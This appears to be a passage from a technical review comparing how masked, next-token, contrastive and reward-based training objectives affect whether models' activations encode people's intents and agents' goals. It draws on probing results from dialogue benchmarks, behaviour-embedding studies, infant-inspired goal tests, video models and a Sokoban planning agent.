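| BERT | Masked, plus next-sentence prediction | General text | 72.7 | 92.3 |
| RoBERTa | Masked | General text | 72.8 | 92.8 |
| DEB | Same as BERT | BERT's, then Reddit | 79.2 | 92.5 |
| GPT-2 | Next-token | General text | 76.6 | 92.5 |
| DialoGPT | Next-token | GPT-2's, then Reddit | 53.0 | 92.6 |
| DialogRPT | Ranking replies | DialoGPT's, then more Reddit | 81.5 | 92.7 |
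| ConveRT | Contrastive | Reddit | 89.9 | – |
| DMI-Small | Contrastive | A small BERT's, then Reddit | 89.8 | 92.4 |
| DMI-Base | Contrastive | RoBERTa's, then Reddit | 91.4 | 93.9 |

Santra and colleagues could not fine-tune ConveRT because only an inference version was still available. T5 scored 60.8% when frozen and 89.1% after fine-tuning, while Blender scored 70.4% when frozen and 91.6% after fine-tuning.

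Dialogue data alone can't explain the contrastive models' lead. DEB and DialoGPT are BERT and GPT-2 trained further on Reddit conversations with the same losses. The extra training raised BERT's frozen score by 6 points but lowered GPT-2's by 24. DialogRPT, which started from a larger version of DialoGPT, scored 81.5% after learning to tell a person's real reply from a random one, a task close to contrastive training.

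The most informative comparison in the table is probably between DEB and DMI-Small. Both started from a version of BERT and were trained further on the same Reddit collection. DMI-Small scored almost 11 points higher, although it had half as many layers and used at most a tenth of the conversations. DEB's training also included next-sentence prediction, the task of predicting whether one passage followed another, which resembles a simple form of contrastive training. Without it, the gap might have been larger.

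Neither masked nor next-token training is consistently better. GPT-2 did better than BERT and RoBERTa, but after training on Reddit, the masked model did far better than the next-token one.

### What fine-tuning can and cannot show

Frozen scores ranged from 53% to 91%, while fine-tuned scores ranged only from 89% to 94%. DialoGPT rose from 53.0% to 92.6%. Every fine-tuned model learned the 77 intents from about 8,000 labelled questions, so the frozen gaps don't reflect a lasting difference in what the models can learn.

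But the narrowing doesn't mean that the frozen models represented intents equally well, because fine-tuning changes the activations and can teach a model to work out, from the words of the question, an intent that it did not encode before. An overseer who fine-tuned a copy of DialoGPT could find out what a customer probably wants, but not whether the original DialoGPT had inferred it.

The frozen scores are also limited because Santra and colleagues' classifier was a multilayer network, which can compute combinations such as the XOR of wording and tone in the dinner-table example. Their results therefore show how easily a small network can recover an intent from the activations, not whether the intent is linearly readable. ConveRT also scored near the top with Wu and Xiong's linear probe, so the nonlinear classifier probably doesn't explain the contrastive advantage. Neither study used control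 tasks like Hewitt and Liang's or edited the activations to test whether the models causally used the intents.

### What else differed between the models

The choice of activations may matter as much as the objective. For masked models, Wu and Xiong used only the activations of the first token, a special marker that BERT's designers intended as a summary of the input. For next-token models, they averaged the activations over all tokens, which worked better than using only the last token's.

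Probing the marker could be unfair to RoBERTa, because its training omits next-sentence prediction and so no loss acts directly on the marker's final activations. RoBERTa was among the worst models in Wu and Xiong's intent test, where some models seemed to contain no useful information, but it matched BERT in Santra and colleagues' test. The two tests also used different datasets and classifiers, so the choice of token may not fully explain the difference. In TOD-BERT, the contrastive loss trains the marker to summarise the message, so some of the loss's benefit may come from putting the intent in the activations that the probe uses.

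A model's starting parameters also matter. DMI-Base began with RoBERTa's, and when Santra and colleagues left out this step, its fine-tuned accuracy on Banking77 fell from 93.9% to 92.3%. They did not report the effect on the frozen model. ConveRT has a different advantage in Wu and Xiong's test because its vectors have 1,024 entries, compared with 768 for most of the other models, which gives a linear probe more features to use.

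These models are all tiny by current standards; the largest in the table, DialogRPT, has 345 million parameters. Larger next-token models may represent requests much more clearly, as they do with false beliefs, so the gaps in the table don't show how today's models would compare.

### Masked and next-token training on the same data

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences by training models of 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, using either the masked or the next-token loss. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve datasets.

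Masked training usually did better, but the size of the advantage depended on the task. The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest models, with 40% of tokens hidden during masked training.

| Task | Masked | Next-token |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Do two questions mean the same thing? | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 84.4 | 71.9 |

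The two objectives gave almost equal results on the review task, which comes closest to measuring an intention. The large gaps were on tasks that compare two sentences. The 610-million-parameter next-token model learned faster at first. After 2,000 of the 42,000 training steps, it averaged 73.6% on these three tasks and the masked model averaged 68.2%, but the masked model later overtook it.

Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the direction of attention changes with it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned all of their models with attention in both directions, so the next-token models had to adapt to a kind of attention they had not used in pretraining. Their results also don't show what a probe could have read from the models before fine-tuning.

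*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison at a larger scale with Ettin, a set of paired models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair differ only in their loss and direction of attention. A masked model with 400 million parameters beat a next-token model with 1 billion on the sentence-inference task, even after the larger model had trained on another 50 billion tokens with a masked loss. Weller and colleagues focused on classification, retrieval and text generation, not intent, but they released the models and more than 200 training checkpoints, so other researchers could run an intent probe on matched pairs.

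One test on frozen models favours some next-token training. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) trained two masked models on the same French medical texts. One switched to next-token training for most of this stage, then returned to the masked loss. They inserted a made-up medical fact into a long document and tested whether a classifier could detect it from the frozen model's representation of the first token. Accuracy was 62.2% for the model that had switched and 51.6% for the other, which is hardly better than guessing.

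Touchent and de la Clergerie think the reason is that next-token training gives feedback on every token, while masked training gives feedback only on the hidden ones. This could also matter for intentions, since a customer may mention the real reason for a letter only once, in the middle. But detecting an inserted fact is easier to define than inferring a purpose, and nobody appears to have run the equivalent test with purposes.

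### A theoretical case for masked training

In *Look Ahead or Look Around?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical reason why masked training might make categories easier for a linear classifier to identify. They use a simplified loss and treat training as linking contexts to the tokens the model must predict from them. If two contexts lead to the same token, training encourages the model to represent them similarly. Texts of the same category should therefore be easier to classify when many such links connect them.

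The toy example has r categories, and every text has s tokens. Each category has its own set of possible tokens for each position. A next-token model always predicts the sixth token from the first five and the seventh from the first six, so contexts of different lengths never share a target. Each category therefore splits into s unconnected groups, for a total of r × s. With masked training, the same context can have targets in several positions, which connects all the texts in a category and leaves only r groups.

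For 77 intents and messages of 20 tokens, this gives 1,540 groups for next-token training and 77 for masked training. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, fewer than the 1,540 groups, so Zhang and colleagues' bound on the classifier's error is lower for masked training. With 1,540 entries or more, this part of the bound would be zero for both objectives. Many current language models have activation vectors longer than that, so next-token training's disadvantage might disappear for a task of this size.

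The theory also assumes that a context and its target nearly always belong to the same category. This is fairly reasonable for topics, because a word like "luggage" is strong evidence that a message is about travel, but less so for purposes, because people use "please" and "tomorrow" in every kind of request.

Zhang and colleagues support the theory with scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. A masked model averaged 80.5, and a next-token model of similar size averaged 72.8. In a separate experiment, they changed next-token training so that the target could be either of the next two tokens, which creates more links. This raised the average from 74.1 to 76.0. However, GLUE has no intent task, and these scores come from fine-tuned models, while the theory is about frozen ones.

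### A model of web users

In *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026), Vernier, Barlier and colleagues at the advertising company Teads combined masked and contrastive training on a different kind of behaviour, web browsing. Each person's browsing history is a sequence of publishers, advertisers and actions such as clicks. For the contrastive loss, they cut each history at a random point and trained the model to match the earlier part with the later part from the same person.

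Adding the model's output to the company's existing click predictor improved predictions by 1.35% on a relative measure of information, and clicks rose by 2.1% in a week-long live test. When Vernier and colleagues skipped the masked and contrastive stage and trained only on clicks, the model's predictions were worse. They did not test the two losses separately, so either could account for most of the benefit.

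They did not measure intent either. Someone may click an advert for running shoes to buy a pair, to compare prices or by accident. The contrastive loss may even favour stable traits over current goals, for the reason Gulati and Nemenman's videos illustrated. A person's language and long-term interests usually appear on both sides of the cut, while the purpose of a single visit may appear on only one.

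Connecting the user model to the click predictor through a single linear layer produced no meaningful improvement, but using at least two nonlinear layers did. This is only indirect evidence about linear readability, because the linear layer had to add something to the many signals the predictor already had. The model was useful in practice, but no one showed that a linear probe could read a person's goals from it.

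### An intent label names a request, not a purpose

The main objection to all the evidence from intent datasets is that their labels are closer to topics than to hidden purposes. Many of the 150 labels in Wu and Xiong's test, such as "tire pressure", "credit score" and "lost luggage", name a topic, so a probe can usually predict them by recognising what the message is about.

Some labels do require more than identifying the topic. "Oil change how" and "oil change when" concern the same subject, as do "report lost card", "damaged card" and "card declined". But even these labels describe only what the speaker openly asks for. If a cardholder and a thief both ask to change a PIN, both requests are labeled "PIN change". That label is correct because both people want a new PIN, but it doesn't show that the thief intends to steal.

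In *INTENDD*, Singhal, Shivasankaran and colleagues (2023) grouped unlabelled requests by shared key phrases and used the groups as substitute labels for contrastive training. A classifier on the model's frozen activations then reached 93.6% on Banking77, about the same as the fully fine-tuned models in Santra and colleagues' test. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the INTENDD model had seen unlabelled Banking77 questions during training. Still, the result suggests that wording reveals a lot about the intents, since groups based on shared phrases should not have helped much otherwise.

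Contrastive training may encourage models to rely on topic. When the mismatched replies are random, most are about another topic, so the model can rule them out without working out what the speaker wants. Santra and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether a reply fitted a conversation, using random wrong replies, and then tested it with wrong replies that people had written to seem relevant. ConveRT's accuracy fell from 79.1% with random wrong replies in the test to 69.6% with the human-written ones, and DMI-Base's fell from 86.9% to 79.2%. Both models therefore seem to rely partly on topic, although DMI-Base still did better than all the next-token models.

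Other results suggest that contrastive training captures more than topic. Santra and colleagues also tested the models on telephone conversations labeled with dialogue acts, such as making a statement, asking a question or agreeing. People do these things whatever the subject, and the labels are closer to what a speaker is trying to do with an utterance. Frozen DMI-Base scored 72.7% and frozen GPT-2 scored 69.2%, a gap of less than 4 points, compared with 15 on Banking77. There was less room for improvement, since the best fine-tuned model reached only 74.5%. DMI-Base still closed about two-thirds of the distance between frozen GPT-2 and that score, compared with 86% on Banking77.

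A better test would keep the topic and wording the same while changing the intention. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) comes closer to this in its test of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model trained on next-token prediction and then tuned further. A linear probe reads the last token of a passage that is identical for both intents in a pair, so any difference in the activations must come from the earlier text. The probe is also tested on phrasings left out of its training. When the researchers removed a clue in the wording, accuracy at layer 6 fell from 100% to 74%, but the signal in the deeper layers remained.

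The perfect score at layer 6 is a reason for caution about the older experiments, which had no such control. The remaining signal suggests that a next-token model can make a speaker's intent linearly readable without contrastive training. But the experiment used only 120 examples and did not compare objectives. The earlier text also still revealed the intent, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe could detect a purpose the speaker was trying to hide.

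## Which objectives recover the goals behind recorded behaviour?

Unlike a written request, a recording of someone walking down a corridor doesn't state what the person wants. Researchers have trained models on recorded behaviour to imitate actions, tell agents apart, fill in hidden steps or predict video. The resulting representations can be used to identify an agent or help a robot learn new tasks. There is much less evidence that they contain the agents' goals, partly because few experiments have compared these representations with the agents' actual goals. One benchmark uses simple animations to test models' expectations about goals directly. The first neural networks tested on it learned to predict efficient movement but not which object an agent preferred.

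### Telling agents apart

*Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) compared two objectives on the same episodes with the same kind of encoder. The encoder turns each observation-action pair into a vector, then averages the vectors over an episode. This average, called an embedding, is meant to describe the agent's policy, or way of choosing actions.

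The first objective is imitation. The encoder embeds one episode, $e_*$, and a second network uses the embedding to predict the same agent's actions in a different episode, $e_+$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}}=-\sum_{(o,a)\in e_+}\log\pi\left(a\mid o,f(e_*)\right)$$

Here o is what the agent observed, a is what it did, and f is the encoder. The loss resembles next-token training, but the embedding can help only if it captures something that stays the same across episodes.

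The second objective, identification, is contrastive. It adds an episode by another agent. Let $d_+$ be the distance between the embeddings of the two episodes by the same agent, and $d_-$ the distance from $e_*$ to the other agent's episode. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{identify}}=\left(1+\exp(d_- - d_+)\right)^{-2}$$

It equals 0.25 when the two distances are the same and falls to 0.014 when the other agent's episode is two units further away. A hybrid objective adds the two losses, with a weight on the second.

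Grover and colleagues tested the encoders in two simulated environments. In RoboSumo, four-legged robots wrestle each other. In ParticleWorld, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target and sends a coded message to a listener, who has to move to that landmark. The encoders embedded the wrestlers and the listeners. To score the embeddings, Grover and colleagues divided the average distance between episodes by the same agent by the average distance between episodes by different agents. A lower ratio means the agents are easier to tell apart.

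| Environment | Test | Imitation | Identification | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboSumo | New pairings of familiar agents | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| RoboSumo | New agents | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| ParticleWorld | New pairings of familiar agents | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| ParticleWorld | New agents | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Imitation did better than identification in RoboSumo, even though the ratio measures almost exactly what the identification loss trains. Identification did better in ParticleWorld. The results differ much less between objectives than between environments, so the data seem to have mattered more than the loss.

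Grover and colleagues also trained new wrestlers that received their opponent's embedding as an extra input. These wrestlers did better against unfamiliar opponents than wrestlers without the embedding. They did worse when given a different opponent's embedding, so their performance depended on the information it contained.

But this information was about which policy was acting, not what it was trying to achieve. The wrestlers all wanted to win. The listeners' goals did change between episodes, because the target landmark changed, but both losses discouraged the encoder from representing this. A listener's target in one episode doesn't help predict its target in the next, so encoding it doesn't help to imitate the next episode. Encoding it also makes two episodes by the same listener look less alike, which raises the identification loss. An encoder trained this way could represent a goal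 that an agent always had, such as a preference for red landmarks, but would tend to lose a goal that lasted for one episode.

### Masked and next-token training on movements

In *PASTA*, Boige, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) compared masked and next-token training on recordings of four kinds of simulated robot. They turned every number in a robot's state and actions, such as the angle of a joint, into a token. They trained small transformers (about 7 million parameters) on the same 680 million tokens and used them as a starting point for robot controllers. Some tests disabled a sensor or changed the strength of gravity.

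After fine-tuning, the masked model did best on average. The direction of attention changed along with the loss, as it did in the text models that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. Pretraining helped much less when the model stayed frozen. Controllers that added a single layer to the frozen model reached near-expert scores less often than small networks trained on the raw observations.

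These results provide little evidence about whether models represent goals. For each robot, the recordings came from ten agents that learned the same task from different random starting parameters, so inferring each agent's goal would not have helped a model predict its movements. The same comparison would be more informative if the recorded robots were heading for different places and the models were probed for each robot's destination.

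### Predicting what different intentions would lead to

Some researchers have built intentions into the training objective. Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, wanted robots to learn from video of other agents, which shows what happened but doesn't include motor commands or rewards. They defined an intention z as an objective that an agent might pursue, such as reaching a certain place, and trained a model to estimate an intention-conditioned value function:

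$$V(s,s_+,z)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s_+)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right]$$

This is the expected number of visits to an outcome $s_+$ by an agent that starts in state $s$ and pursues $z$ as well as possible. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later visits.

The walker in the corridor can show how the training works. It repeats four steps:

1. Take one recorded step, such as a step to the right that leaves the walker one step from the right-hand door.
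2. Pick a possible goal and a possible outcome from the states in the recordings. Suppose the goal is the right-hand door.
3. Estimate whether the recorded step served that goal. If $U_z(s)$ is the current estimate of how well an agent in state s can achieve z, and $r_z(s)$ is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the advantage of moving from s to s′ is $A=r_z(s)+\gamma U_z(s')-U_z(s)$.
4. Move the estimate of V towards the value that the recorded step implies, giving the step more weight if its advantage is not negative.

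Suppose γ is 0.5 and the walk ends at the door. A position one step from the door is then worth 0.5, two steps away 0.25, and three steps away 0.125. From two steps away, a step right, toward the door, has an advantage of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0, the highest possible once the estimates are correct. A step left has an advantage of 0.5 × 0.125 − 0.25, or about −0.19. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, steps like the first got a weight of 0.9 and steps like the second got 0.1.

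The same step to the right gets a low weight when the goal in step 2 is the left-hand door. The model therefore learns how people would move to reach each door, even from a video of someone who wanted the right-hand one. The algorithm draws the goals at random and never estimates which door the recorded walker wanted.

The representation that Ghosh and colleagues pass on to the robot can't contain that inference either. They split the value function into three parts:

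$$V(s,s_+,z)\approx\phi(s)^\top\,T(z)\,\psi(s_+)$$

The robot uses φ(s), which depends only on the current state, so two walkers standing in the same spot have the same φ(s) even if they want different doors. The state can include a little history. In Ghosh and colleagues' Atari experiments, it covered four consecutive frames. That much history might show which way someone is moving, but not a preference that only becomes clear over a long sequence of choices.

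Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the three-part approximation is accurate, the value of pursuing any of the modelled intentions is a weighted sum of the entries in φ(s), whatever the reward. A linear probe could therefore estimate how promising a situation is, such as how easily someone could reach the right-hand door from their current position, but that estimate would not show whether they want to reach it.

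Their probes gave this some support. They trained several representations on recordings of a four-legged robot in a maze, then fitted linear estimates of the value of reaching ten randomly chosen places. The average error was 11.9 with their method and 12.9 with contrastive training that matched states to later states from the same recording. The gap is not large, since each figure had an uncertainty of about 1. The estimated value increased in the right direction 74% of the time with their method and 63% with contrastive training, which is a clearer difference.

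Modelling many intentions also seems to have helped. When Ghosh and colleagues modelled only the average behaviour in the recordings, the robot did worse in large mazes but not in medium-sized ones.

The method could misread intentions because it judges a step by where the agent ended up, as the recordings don't show which action the agent chose. If a gust of wind pushes the walker towards the right-hand door, the method treats the step as one that someone who wanted that door would take. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimates too optimistic in environments that involve chance, but they found that it caused no major problems in their experiments.

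The evaluation covered the method's value estimates, how well linear probes could predict a skilled player's actions, and how well agents learned new tasks. It did not compare anything the model had learned with the true goals of the agents in the recordings. The trained value function might still help recover those goals. For a recording of someone walking towards one of several doors, one could add up the advantages over the whole walk under each possible goal and check whether the highest total matched the door the walker wanted.

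### Inferring an intention from the next step

Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models*, do have the model infer an intention from the data. They assume that many users with different tasks produced the recordings, which include actions but no rewards or task labels. An encoder looks at the agent's next state and action, (s′, a′), and produces a vector z. A second network, q, uses z and the current state and action to predict a state $s_f$ from later in the same recording. Training maximises

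$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(s_f\mid s,a,z)\right]-\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(z\mid s',a')\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the future. The second measures how far the distribution of z moves from a fixed bell curve, which penalises the encoder for making z depend on the next step. So z should keep only information that improves the predictions enough to outweigh this penalty. In practice, Zheng and colleagues replace the first term with a flow-matching loss, which trains a model to turn random noise into realistic samples, in this case future states.

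Inferring goals of the kind Andreas described for text can help the model meet this objective, since an agent's goal affects where it will be later. But z can encode anything about the next step that helps with prediction. If some users move their robots quickly and others slowly, z might encode speed.

The encoder also has very little evidence, because it sees only one state and action. A walker's second step to the right is further evidence for the right-hand door, but the encoder can't combine it with the first step unless the state records that step. Zheng and colleagues assume that consecutive steps serve the same intention, but concede that reducing a whole recording to pairs of consecutive steps may not always capture what the user originally intended.

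Zheng and colleagues checked what z contained, but only by eye. In one task, a robot arm picks up a blue block from the left and places it on the right. They projected the values of z along this path onto two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data. The points for picking and placing formed separate clusters, but were mixed together when they used two earlier ways of representing intentions. They conclude that their method can infer intentions that match the true ones.

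The plots are weak evidence for that conclusion. The arm is in a different place when it picks up the block than when it puts it down, and it holds the block only part of the time, so z could separate the two phases without encoding a purpose. Picking and placing are also two stages of one task. A stronger test would be to record the arm in the same position on its way to two different destinations, then train a linear probe on z to predict the destination in new recordings.

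Most of the evidence for the method is about performance on later tasks. On 40 simulated tasks, Zheng and colleagues report a median 1.8-fold improvement in returns over other ways of pretraining, and success rates 36% higher. These gains don't require z to match anyone's goal. When the robot learns a new task, the method draws values of z at random, predicts the future states each would lead to, and favours the values with the highest reward. A varied set of possible futures could be enough, even if none of them matched what a particular user wanted.

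Removing z lowered performance in two tasks, but the version without z also used a simpler method for turning predictions into actions, so z may not account for the whole difference. Some of the recordings also came from exploration programs, which seek out unfamiliar states, so those recordings had no users with separate tasks for the model to discover.

### Testing expectations about goals

A more direct approach is to show a model how an agent behaves and test whether the model can predict what the agent will do when the situation changes. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) borrowed such tests from research on infants. In a classic experiment, babies watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The experimenters then swapped the toys. The babies looked longer when the hand reached to the left for the bear than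 when it reached to the right for the ball, which suggests they had expected it to go for the same toy, not the same place.

In the benchmark, simple shapes move around a grid. A model sees eight trials in which, for example, a shape always goes to the same one of two objects. It then sees two endings, one that fits the shape's apparent goal and one that doesn't. The model passes if its largest prediction error is higher for the ending that doesn't fit, so guessing would score 50%. In the preference test, the shape takes an unfamiliar path in the ending that fits and repeats its earlier path in the one that doesn't, so a model that has only learned the path should fail.

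Gandhi and colleagues based their neural networks on ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018. Such networks summarise an agent's past behaviour in a vector and use it to predict what the agent will do next. Gandhi and colleagues point out that the original ToMnet was trained and tested on episodes from the same distribution, which makes it hard to know how flexible its predictions were.

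Two networks learned to predict the shape's next action, a method called behaviour cloning, and a third learned to predict the next frame of video. One action network was feedforward. The other action network and the video network were recurrent, which means they processed the earlier trials in order. The networks trained on 28,000 episodes that were simpler than the tests and in which the shapes always behaved as expected. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each network judged correctly.

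| Test | Actions, feedforward | Actions, recurrent | Video, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to its preferred object | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| A new agent may have other preferences | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| The preferred object may be out of reach | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| The agent takes an efficient path to its goal | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| An agent that was inefficient before may be so again | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
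| The agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its goal | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

The networks were good at predicting efficient paths, but the other results suggest that they had learned rules about movement and not much about what each agent wanted. In the preference test, the recurrent networks predicted about 70% of the time that the shape would go to the closer object, whichever object it had chosen before. The feedforward network scored well below chance because it had associated the shape with a location. When a barrier blocked the goal, the networks often predicted that the shape would head straight for the object without first fetching the key to remove the barrier.

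The two recurrent networks did about equally badly on preferences, although one predicted actions and the other predicted pixels. Gandhi and colleagues also tried offline reinforcement learning with a reward based on the shape's distance from its goal, and this performed much like behaviour cloning. Changing the objective therefore made little difference here, at least with networks of this design.

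The training episodes included agents with consistent preferences, but the two objects were always right next to the agent. The networks learned to predict those episodes but failed when the objects were further away and the agent had to travel. Training seems to have rewarded them for inferring a preference when the objects were nearby, without making the inference general enough to use when they were not. A probe trained and tested only on episodes with nearby objects could have given a misleadingly good result.

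The benchmark can't rule out that the vector summarising the earlier trials did contain the preference but the rest of the network failed to use it. A linear probe on that vector could test whether the preference was there.

### A model with goals built in

A computer can do well on these tests. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022), a program that assumes from the start that agents have goals scored at least 94.9% on every test.

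For each agent, the program estimates how likely the agent is to choose each object. Suppose its counts start at one red choice and one blue choice. If the agent then picks blue in all eight trials, the estimated probability that it will pick blue again is 9/10. For a different agent, the estimate starts at 1/2, so the program doesn't transfer the first agent's preference. If the blue object is out of reach, the program removes it from the options and predicts that the agent will go to the red one.

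The program also estimates how efficient the agent is. It assumes that an agent chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here Q(s, a) is minus the total cost of reaching the goal after taking action a, and β measures efficiency. For example, suppose cost is the number of steps and our walker is two steps from the right-hand door. Going right takes two steps, while going left takes four because the walker has to come back. With β = 0.69, the walker goes right with probability 0.8, as in the original example. With a higher β, it would step in the wrong direction less often. The program can estimate β from how direct an agent's paths are, so that it no longer assumes a wandering agent is efficient.

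Bayes' rule then combines the evidence. An ending counts as implausible if it greatly changes the estimates or is hard to explain at all. Each goal is an explicit variable with its own probability, so an overseer could read it without a probe.

This success shows that the eight trials contain enough evidence to identify the preference, so the neural networks did not fail for lack of information. It doesn't show that any training objective leads a model to discover goals, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplied the idea of a goal, the rules of the grid and a method for planning in it. The program also received the positions of the objects directly instead of working them out from images. The researchers note that building such models takes more effort as the environment and the goals become more complex.

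Training labels can also supply mental states in advance. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained small transformers to answer questions about where a character in a story thinks an object is. The models were then tested on questions they had not trained on, about what one character thinks another believes. With three possible answers, their average accuracy was between 1.7 and 2.4 times the chance level. But the training answers stated the characters' beliefs, and people who watch recorded behaviour have no such answers to learn from.

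### Predicting features instead of pixels

The video network in the baby benchmark had to predict every pixel of the next frame. That could be a poor way to learn about goals. In a film of someone walking past a tree, the moving leaves may contribute more to the error than the direction the person takes. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, avoids this by predicting features that it learns for itself. It hides part of a video and minimises

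$$\mathcal{L}=\left\|\,p\left(f(x_{\text{visible}})\right)-\bar f(x_{\text{hidden}})\,\right\|_1$$

The encoder f computes features of the visible part of a video clip, and the predictor p uses them to estimate the features of the hidden part. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, $\bar f$, computes the target features. The model can leave out details that are unpredictable, such as the movement of leaves. It could also leave out a person's goal if the goal is hard to infer from a short clip, because the loss doesn't require the features to include it.

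*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA on physics, using a method much like the baby benchmark's. One video in each pair showed something impossible, such as a ball that rolled behind a screen and vanished. V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs on one benchmark, 66% on a second and 62% on a third. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

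The two models also differed in their training data and other training details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting features. Garrido and colleagues' experiments with V-JEPA are better controlled. V-JEPA's usual training hides one region of the picture for the whole clip. When they hid random pixels instead, accuracy on the first benchmark fell by only about 5 points. When they hid the usual region plus the last quarter of the clip, so that the model had to predict the future, the results were slightly worse than with the usual training, even though the tests require predictions about the future.

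A masked model might copy a visible ending instead of inferring what leads to it. Seeing later frames during training doesn't seem to have interfered much with learning physical rules, but it might interfere more with learning to infer goals. A rule such as "objects don't vanish" holds in every video, so the model has millions of chances to learn it. But it has to infer a walker's choice of door separately for each walk.

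V-JEPA's accuracy depended heavily on its training data. It was almost at chance after training only on short clips of simple motions, such as throwing something, and highest after training on instructional videos. Just 128 hours of instructional videos were enough for over 70% accuracy on every property tested.

V-JEPA typically processes three or four seconds of video at a time, so it would struggle with the baby benchmark, which requires learning what an agent prefers from eight earlier trials. A failure to infer goals could be evidence against feature prediction only if the model had a longer memory.

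Such a test would also need to check where in the video the error occurs. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared V-JEPA's error over the whole picture with its error at the place and time of the physical violation. For one version of the model, partway through training on videos from cameras worn by young children, the two measures gave different results on 28.7% of 150 pairs of possible and impossible videos. In 19 pairs, the total error was correctly higher for the impossible video but the error at the violation was not, so the model passed for the wrong reason. In the other 24, the error at the violation was correctly higher but the total error was not. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs.

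Xu and Cai, like Garrido and colleagues, tested objects rather than agents, but the same check would work for goals. Suppose a shape that has always chosen the blue object turns towards the red one. If the model has inferred the shape's preference, the error should rise around the shape at the moment it turns. A higher error elsewhere in the picture would not show whether the model had inferred that preference.

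## What does learning from reward make a model represent?

Training on reward can lead an agent to represent its own plans so clearly that experimenters can read them with linear probes and change them. There is less evidence that it leads an agent to represent what someone else is trying to do. In experiments with partners, agents came to encode traits such as how fast a partner worked, mostly when that information could help them get more reward. The effect of reward is harder to isolate in language models, because they learn from text before they learn from reward.

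A probe meant to detect another agent's goal can easily detect the model's own plan instead. Take again the partner that opens doors for the walker. If it infers that the walker wants the right-hand door, it plans to open that door, so a probe could predict the walker's goal by detecting the plan. The button that opens both doors can help distinguish the goal from the plan. When the partner is unsure enough to press it, its plan is the same whichever door the walker wants, so a probe that still picks the more likely door must be detecting something other than the plan.

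### Plans for pushing boxes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent that plays Sokoban had learned to plan. The agent was model-free, meaning that it had no built-in simulator of the game for trying out moves. In their version of Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. Planning ahead helps because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

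The agent's network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board in each of its three layers, and updates them three times before each move. For every square, linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The labels, which could also be "never", came from what the agent did in the rest of the game.

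The smallest probes took only the network's 32 activations for one square as input, so with five possible answers they had 160 parameters. They did far better than probes given the board itself. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations made little difference, which suggests that the network stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some games, the network began with a short route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one. It also seemed to extend several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These are selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also ran a test on 1,000 games, making the agent stand still for the first five steps to give the network 15 extra updates. The probes predicted the agent's later moves more accurately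 as the updates went on. During training, the plans became readable at about the same time as the agent began to solve more puzzles when given this extra time.

To test whether the plans influenced the agent's actions, Bush and colleagues designed levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction such as "down" to the activations for the square where the long route began. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in percent, with random directions for comparison.

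| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained directions did much better than the random ones, especially in the last layer. Results varied widely between sets of random directions, so a single random direction would have been an unreliable control.

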